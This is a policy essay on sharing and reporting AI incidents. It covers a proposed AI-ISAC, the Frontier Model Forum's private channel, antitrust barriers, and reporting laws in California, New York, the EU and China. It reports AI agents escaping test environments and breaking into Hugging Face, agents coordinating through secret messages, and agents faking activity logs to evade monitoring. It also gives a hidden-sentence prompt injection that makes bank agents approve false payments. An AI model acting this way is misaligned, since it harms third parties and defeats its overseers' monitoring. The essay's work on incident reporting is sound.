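Gold Eagle would be a poor substitute for an AI-ISAC because it handles only software vulnerabilities. For example, criminals might discover that hiding a certain sentence in an invoice makes several banks' AI agents approve false payments. There might be no software bug to patch, but an ISAC could send the sentence to its members within the hour so they could block it while the developers worked on the model.

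The case for a separate AI-ISAC depends on how different AI threats are from older ones. Banks already have FS-ISAC, which could also circulate warnings about AI threats. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told CyberScoop that phishing with AI tools may turn out to be "still phishing", in which case existing bodies could handle it, but he allowed that something about AI might prove fundamentally different. Attacks on AI systems seem to be partly familiar and partly new, since a bank's security team would recognise the fraud but might not understand why it worked on the model.

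The AI-ISAC's scope would matter more than who ran it. If it covered only security threats, it would leave out accidents, as CISA's playbook does. Covering accidents too would require members who understood both, and legal protection that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 mostly does not offer.

Matthew Mittelsteadt, another of the researchers whose comments Rosen and O'Brien collected, proposes expanding the clearinghouse. In his Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, the leading AI and cloud companies would pool signals from their networks to find and stop malicious AI agents. He would model it on the Global Signal Exchange, which does something similar for fraud.

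The exchange could help with accidents as well as attacks. To a cloud company, an agent that escaped from a developer's test may look much like one sent by a criminal, so the exchange might detect an escape before the developer noticed it, which no voluntary reporting system can do. But competitors might then learn of the failure before the developer did, so developers would probably want rules on how competitors could use the information before they agreed to join.

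## Information sharing among frontier developers

Mittelsteadt's exchange would depend on rival companies trusting one another with news of their failures. Six of them already have a private channel for some of this information. In March 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reports that the channel has made members' models safer, but it has not said how much members share, so outsiders cannot verify this.

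### Who belongs to the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it and a board of their representatives oversees it. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, well below the $10–25 million that Croxton and colleagues proposed for a national hub. Its *Annual Report* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company. Four work in policy or public affairs, and none represents users, researchers or the government.

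To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. A 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page also lists requirements to publish guidelines for managing risks, have safety reviews that could delay a launch, and commit to at least three years of financial support.

The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. This definition is loose enough that a developer six months behind the leaders would normally qualify, because its model would still outperform the leaders' models from a year ago.

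### What members can share

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information. The last column of the table gives an example of an event that might fit each category.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Possible event |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | A disguised request gets past several companies' filters |
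| Threats | Likely attackers and their methods | Criminals try to steal a model's weights |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological weapons, hacking, autonomy | A model in testing turns out to be able to escape its test environment |

The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety that are unique to frontier AI. It would not cover a model that unfairly rejects loan applications, and it probably would not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

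The Forum's three categories are closer to flaws than to incidents, and none is specifically for incidents. A developer could tell other developers that its model was able to escape a test, which is a capability, without telling them that the model had escaped on a particular day or what it did next.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use shared information. All relate to safety or security, and they include testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company could therefore use a jailbreak reported by a rival to build a better filter, but presumably not to win over the rival's customers. Such limits are hard to enforce because an engineer who hears that a competitor has to retrain a model also learns that its next release may be late, and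 she can't forget that when she goes back to work.

The Forum says it has legal and technical arrangements that keep exchanges confidential and protect intellectual property. It does not appear to have published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether a member can hide its name from the others, or what would happen to a member that leaked information. Hiding the name would be difficult anyway, because each member would have only five others to guess from.

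One shared agreement saves a lot of legal work. Without the Forum, each pair of companies might need its own terms on secrecy and use, which would mean up to 15 agreements for six companies and up to 190 for twenty.

Governments do not receive what members share through the channel. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how it might share information with them. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that many developers have their own voluntary arrangements with the US government. Outside researchers also have no access to the channel, though they can read the Forum's public papers.

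### What they have actually shared

The Forum has named two early cases of information sharing, both from before the agreement. Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, and the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Both companies were willing to publish this work, so the cases do not show that either would tell its rivals something it wanted to keep secret.

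The evidence since the agreement has been less specific. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum said that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts about biology and hacking that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May it called the first year's results promising and said that they included concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no count, dates or example of a company fixing a weakness because another had warned it.

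Some of this reticence is reasonable, because criminals could use a published collection of jailbreaks. But publishing how many warnings members exchanged in a year, and how many they acted on, would not help anyone attack a model.

The channel's limits are clearest in the case of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a blog post aimed at companies that buy AI, relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were sharing detection methods through the Forum to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models.

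Meserole described more limited cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes him as telling Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, they had not discussed countering it at all. Both accounts may be true if the companies compared signs of an attack without planning a joint response. But Meserole runs the Forum, so his account deserves more weight than a second-hand blog post.

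Distillation costs all these companies money, so they have a strong reason to cooperate against it. But a joint response could mean several companies refusing to serve the same customers, which looks like a boycott. Explaining how an agent escaped carries much less legal risk, so even if lawyers slowed cooperation against distillation, they would not necessarily be stricter about sharing information on a company's own accidents.

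The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* also sets out a public method for scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities they unlock, and how easy they are to find and use. A common scale could help any custodian decide which reports to read first. The Forum has not yet established whether different people would give the same jailbreak similar scores, and is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

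### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and sharing information can make such agreements easier. If one developer tells another how a jailbreak works, that has little effect on competition. But if it adds that it will hold back its next model for three months while it fixes the problem, the other developer learns that it doesn't need to hurry its own model or cut its prices.

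Courts judge many forms of cooperation case by case, under the "rule of reason". But they treat some agreements as illegal however good the motive, and an agreement to hold back products might be one of them. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

In 2023 Anthropic asked for clearer guidance on how AI companies could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust laws. According to Just Security, the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and had issued no guidance specific to AI security by August 2026. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but getting one often takes months.

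The Just Security article says that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust fears as a central reason for not cooperating more. It comes from the Law Reform Institute, which has campaigned to change the law, and it acknowledges that rivalry may also play a part. Citing legal advice is a convenient way to refuse a competitor's request for help. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Six companies signed the Forum's agreement without any antitrust exemption, which is some evidence for Miller's view.

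Cybersecurity companies also worried a decade ago that sharing information could violate antitrust law. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Enough doubt remained that Congress included an antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Federal guidance would probably reassure AI companies only in part, because it can't stop private plaintiffs or state officials from suing.

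### A bill to protect sharing

In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill with a similar exemption for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would let companies exchange information and help each other with six kinds of risk, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, contain or shut them down. The exemption would probably cover a report on the OpenAI agent that got online during training in September.

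The bill has several safeguards:

- The companies must act in good faith and for security purposes, with no more than an "insubstantial" part of what they do serving any other purpose.
- A company that receives information must have reasonable internal controls on its use.
- If somebody sues, the company has to prove that it met the conditions on good faith and purpose.
- The exemption for sharing does not allow price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price information.

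These conditions are sensible, but they may not fully reassure a cautious lawyer. A safety researcher who explains why an agent misbehaved will often reveal something about how her company trains its models, and the company might later have to convince a court that the disclosure was incidental.

The exemption would also cover only antitrust law, so the FTC could still demand anything OpenAI sent Google. Google might not want a candid account of an escape, because if it failed to act on the warning and its own agent later hurt someone, the victim's lawyers could show that Google had known about the danger.

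*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, names the Forum as one body through which companies could share information. Google is the only frontier developer it lists among the bill's supporters. AIP's page on the bill shows no action after its introduction.

The bill's other half is more controversial. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they notified the Justice Department first. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if the delay seemed likely to increase the risks overall.

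By autumn the argument was mostly about such slowdowns. A lawsuit filed in September accused Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). That month the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration suspected the companies of trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

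Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. However, the Chamber had asked them about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so their answers are a poor guide to their views on sharing incident reports.

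Congress could pass the bill's information-sharing provisions and leave slowdowns for later. That would delay the part that supporters of a coordinated pause may care about more, but an exemption for warnings alone would be much harder to describe as an attempt to shut out competitors.

### Is a developers' club a good idea?

In a small group, people who build safeguards at one company can talk to their counterparts at another without first explaining terms like "jailbreak" to an official. Members can move quickly, and each knows it may later need the others' help. The Forum argues that its narrow scope keeps the information useful and encourages members to keep taking part. A national hub that accepted reports on everything from biased hiring tools to stolen model weights would find it hard to offer the same advantages.

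The club is less convincing as a way to learn about its members' failures. All six would suffer if the public lost confidence in frontier AI, so none has much reason to insist that another publish an embarrassing report. No outsider can check whether a warning led to a fix. As in any voluntary system, a member may free ride without penalty, although the other five would probably notice a long silence sooner than a custodian with hundreds of contributors would.

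The Forum also recommends that governments define reportable incidents precisely, and says that voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than mandatory reporting. It warns against rules under which sharing information with other companies would trigger a duty to tell a regulator, because companies would then share less with each other. Both points are reasonable, and people without a stake in the matter have made similar arguments about near misses. But if governments followed this advice and set up no voluntary channel of their own, accounts of many near misses at frontier developers might reach only the Forum's other members. The Forum stated in its slides for a NIST workshop in May that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

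An independent auditor could reduce the problem without giving everyone access to the channel. The auditor would read the record of exchanges, check a sample of the fixes and publish the totals. Members could also send de-identified accounts of serious near misses to a custodian with no power to punish them.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it is modelled on the US body that oversees brokers and investment firms. It would set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents, and accredit outside auditors, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays reporting by The Information. This could supply some of the scrutiny that the Forum lacks. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI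 and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies plan to set it up without government oversight. Much would therefore depend on who chose its leaders. The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Developers outside the club

The Forum's members do not include SpaceX's AI business or any startups. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into, is not a member either, so it could not have received a warning through the channel. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with other frontier companies, and in May it was still describing this as future work.

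Chinese developers are a harder case, although some would probably meet the Forum's definition of a frontier developer on capability alone. Meserole told Congress that foreign models were once 12 to 18 months behind American ones and are now 4 to 6 months behind, partly because of distillation. But the Forum's members regard Chinese distillation as a threat they need to defend against, and Schiff's bill lists the theft or distillation of AI by China among the risks it covers. Meserole has also asked for guidance on what companies may share under export control law, which suggests that this law is an obstacle in addition to antitrust.

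Leaving these developers out creates risks for everyone else. A distilled model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and several Chinese companies let anyone download their models. Suppose Anthropic finds that its newest model can help with a dangerous kind of hacking and warns the other five members, who all add filters. If a downloadable model reaches the same level six months later, a criminal can run it without a filter. The private warning would have delayed the threat by six months, which is useful mainly if someone uses that time to repair the systems the criminal would attack.

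Sharing the dangerous details more widely would make this worse. But members could publish safer lessons, such as how to check a server for gaps, without admitting anyone new to the Forum. These lessons would help a laboratory in Beijing or a startup in Paris as much as they would help Google.

### Did the companies warn each other in 2026?

The public record, including the Forum's accounts and a Just Security article discussing the Hugging Face breach, does not show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else told other developers about the year's containment failures before announcing them. The agreement's categories would probably have allowed such disclosure, at least for the capabilities and weaknesses involved.

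One indirect clue is Matias and Zhang's finding that other developers quickly discovered similar incidents of their own after the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had given them a detailed warning long before the announcement, they would presumably have found those incidents sooner. A warning only a day or two ahead would still be consistent with the finding.

OpenAI and Anthropic can coordinate when they want to, as their joint statement on cryptography in December showed. But that statement was about weaknesses in other people's systems, and neither company had to admit a mistake to the other.

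The Forum could show whether its private agreement gave members early warning by publishing when they first received an alert about agents leaving their test environments. An alert before the Hugging Face breach became public would have given the other five members extra time to check their own systems. If there was no such alert, they learned of the danger when everyone else did, and OpenAI's public disclosure did more for their safety than the agreement.

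## Government reporting duties and their secrecy rules

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the public. California law already required developers to report serious AI incidents, but state officials said it did not cover the breach. New York, Illinois, the European Union and China have also passed reporting requirements. California and New York exempt the reports from their public-records laws and will publish only yearly summaries.

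### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 100 trillion trillion computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
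- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

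This is a very high threshold. If a criminal gang stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the first item until somebody got hurt, whereas Moran's federal bill would require the developer to report the theft itself.

California's frontier AI law requires developers to report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They have 15 days from discovering an incident, according to the law's reporting section as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal that accepts confidential submissions from developers and the public.

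The secrecy rules mostly keep reports away from journalists and competitors. The office or the state's Attorney General may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. The reporting section doesn't stop any of them from using the report against the company that sent it. Warner's 2026 bill is similar, but a Californian developer isn't allowed to avoid this risk by not reporting.

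SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing certain staff for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. This protection probably would not cover an engineer who wanted to report an ordinary near miss. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

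### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word but allows only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has.

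Suppose a monitor flags a model at 9 a.m. on Monday for rewriting its own activity logs, and a researcher confirms at noon on Wednesday that the incident is reportable. If the alert alone justified a reasonable belief, the New York report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the company had no basis for that belief until the researcher confirmed it, the report is due at noon on Saturday. California would allow about two weeks in either case. New York's shorter deadline helps officials respond, but the first report will often contain guesses. Both states let developers amend reports later.

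In New York, a new office within the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, holds the reports. The office must consider passing them to the state's Attorney General, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty clause names only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company must report but apparently faces no fine under this law if it doesn't.

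Large developers will pay the office's running costs. This gives it steadier funding than NIST's AI centre has, but the companies may expect some say in how it spends their money.

California and New York can both let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of their own. New York would still require a copy of each report. California's reporting section does not, so the state might stop receiving incident reports directly if Congress created a federal reporting duty and California accepted it.

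The table lists the main reporting duties. The EU entries are based on Wei and Heim and on Arnold and Llerena.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records law; may go to other agencies |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, and copies sent to other agencies stay exempt |
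| EU AI Act | Serious incident, affecting safety or rights | Initial report first, with details later | National regulators | Sharing with non-EU countries allowed under confidentiality agreements |

### Why the Hugging Face breach arguably didn't count

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the breach against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the part about deception could apply. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had not designed its evaluation of hacking skills to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because in July outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

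The evidence of deception has since become stronger. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes a late August report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Around 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which is a very clear case of subverting a developer's monitoring.

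The remaining question is whether the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest requirement to satisfy, since a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass injury. One could reply that hundreds of agents cooperating in an unauthorised cyberattack is exactly the kind of conduct the law lists. Lawyers could reasonably disagree, so a company would have a respectable argument for not reporting the breach.

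Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August, before METR and Redwood reported, that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office also told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That argument is fair for stolen passwords but much less persuasive for agents that escape and attack third parties. According to Mission Local, the law didn't cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta or the hijacked German website either.

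Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition requires people to know, before they report, things that often only an investigation can establish, such as whether a model deceived its developer or what the event implies about future risk. They would base the duty on whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or revealed a failure of safeguards. The Hugging Face breach would have qualified on all three grounds.

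The state might learn very little even from a reportable incident. California and New York both ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain statement, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI could have met these requirements in a paragraph without explaining how hard the test environment was to escape, how it detected the breach or whether it had seen warning signs. CISA asks for far more in its voluntary checklist. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to set more detailed requirements and to investigate.

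OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and others on putting SB 53 into practice, says California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. On 18 November the governor's office published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are only proposals, so the existing threshold still applies.

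### Secret summaries of internal risk

SB 53 creates a second confidential channel, which may be more useful for near misses. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A developer could use a summary to disclose that agents kept probing the limits of their test environments, even if no single attempt was reportable. New York has a similar rule.

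New York and California differ on who else may read the summaries. New York's office can pass them to other government bodies. California's clause on sharing mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not these summaries, even though the state staff who handle them may know more about unreleased models than anyone in the federal government. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing because the federal government would have to deal with most threats to national security.

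A duty to summarise assessments also gives companies a reason to do fewer of them. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the law sets no minimum standard, a company can disclose less by assessing less, or less rigorously.

### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act covers a broader range of incidents than California's law. According to Wei and Heim, it requires companies to report "serious incidents" to national regulators, and a single definition covers both safety and rights. An algorithm that discriminated against loan applicants might therefore be reportable in Europe if the harm were serious enough, but not in California. Wei and Heim still find the definition somewhat ambiguous, so European companies may also be unsure which incidents they must report.

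The Act lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision. It would be odd for American officials to learn about incidents at American companies from European officials, but OpenAI did notify European authorities of the Hugging Face breach.

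China's reporting duty is older and depends on what a system produces. Rules from August 2023 require providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems, and to report any "illegal content" to the government. Wei and Heim described these rules as they stood in July 2025. An agent that quietly broke into a server might produce no illegal content. The user channel is more relevant to incident reporting, since users rarely complain to a government agency.

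### No public count yet

No authority appears to have published the number of AI incident reports it has received under these laws. OpenAI's notice to the European authorities is the clearest sign that any government has received one. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

The first official figures on critical safety incidents should come from California, whose first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required reports. New York's first summary is due a year later. Both must be anonymised and aggregated, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

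California's first total could well be zero, because officials and journalists have said the best-known incidents of 2026 didn't qualify. A zero would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies missed serious incidents, or that they decided the definition didn't apply. If the total were one, it would be hard to keep that report anonymous. The office could make its summary more useful by adding how many reports it received from the public and how many fell short of the threshold.

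### A line between Washington and Beijing

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, each describing a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that, before the leaders met, economic officials had discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

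The quoted announcements don't define an incident, name the offices that would run the channel, set a deadline for using it or mention secrecy. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the meeting had produced no formal AI agreement, so there may be few other written details.

ChinaTechNews's headline compares the channel to a nuclear hotline, which may describe its purpose better than "incident reporting" does. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Officials can use a hotline to keep a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict without having to collect near misses, find patterns or tell other developers what went wrong.

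Suppose AI agents that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Beijing might suspect a state attack, and a quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation. But the American official could explain what had happened only if the company had already told the government. If nobody had been hurt, the company could argue that California's law didn't require a report. Even if the law did require one, California might not receive it until two weeks later. The White House's October demand for immediate disclosure could get this information to the government sooner if companies comply. China would need an equivalent source of information about its own developers, and a duty to report illegal content seems unlikely to provide it.

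### What a duty does to voluntary reports

A legal duty to report can reveal serious incidents that a company would rather hide. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois, regards mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But severe events are rare, and Wei and Heim argue that mandatory reports alone may therefore provide too little to learn from. They report a consensus among safety researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

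New York's law could make companies more guarded about near misses without punishing anyone for reporting them. For example, a developer might tell a voluntary custodian on 1 March that a model hid its actions from a monitor but did no damage. If the Attorney General decided in April that this was a critical safety incident, the voluntary report would help to show that the company had grounds on 1 March for a reasonable belief that one had occurred, and that it missed the 72-hour deadline. To avoid that risk, a careful lawyer would remove the word "hid" from the report or advise against filing it.

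A developer's own safety promises create a similar problem. Both states require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it, and New York can fine those that don't. In a candid account of a near miss, a developer might admit that staff had skipped a check the framework describes, which would be evidence of a violation.

These laws are too new for anyone to have measured such effects. Companies kept disclosing incidents through the autumn of 2026 despite lawsuits and federal investigations, so legal risk doesn't stop disclosure entirely. But Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A broad reporting duty would reduce that disadvantage by making their competitors report too.

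Arnold and Llerena suggest a reporting duty that covers more events but is less burdensome. Companies could report most events periodically, perhaps in anonymised and combined form, and would have to give immediate notice only of the few emergencies. Lawmakers could add that a near-miss report sent in good faith to a recognised custodian is not evidence that a company missed a deadline or breached its framework. The reporting sections of the California and New York laws contain no such protection.
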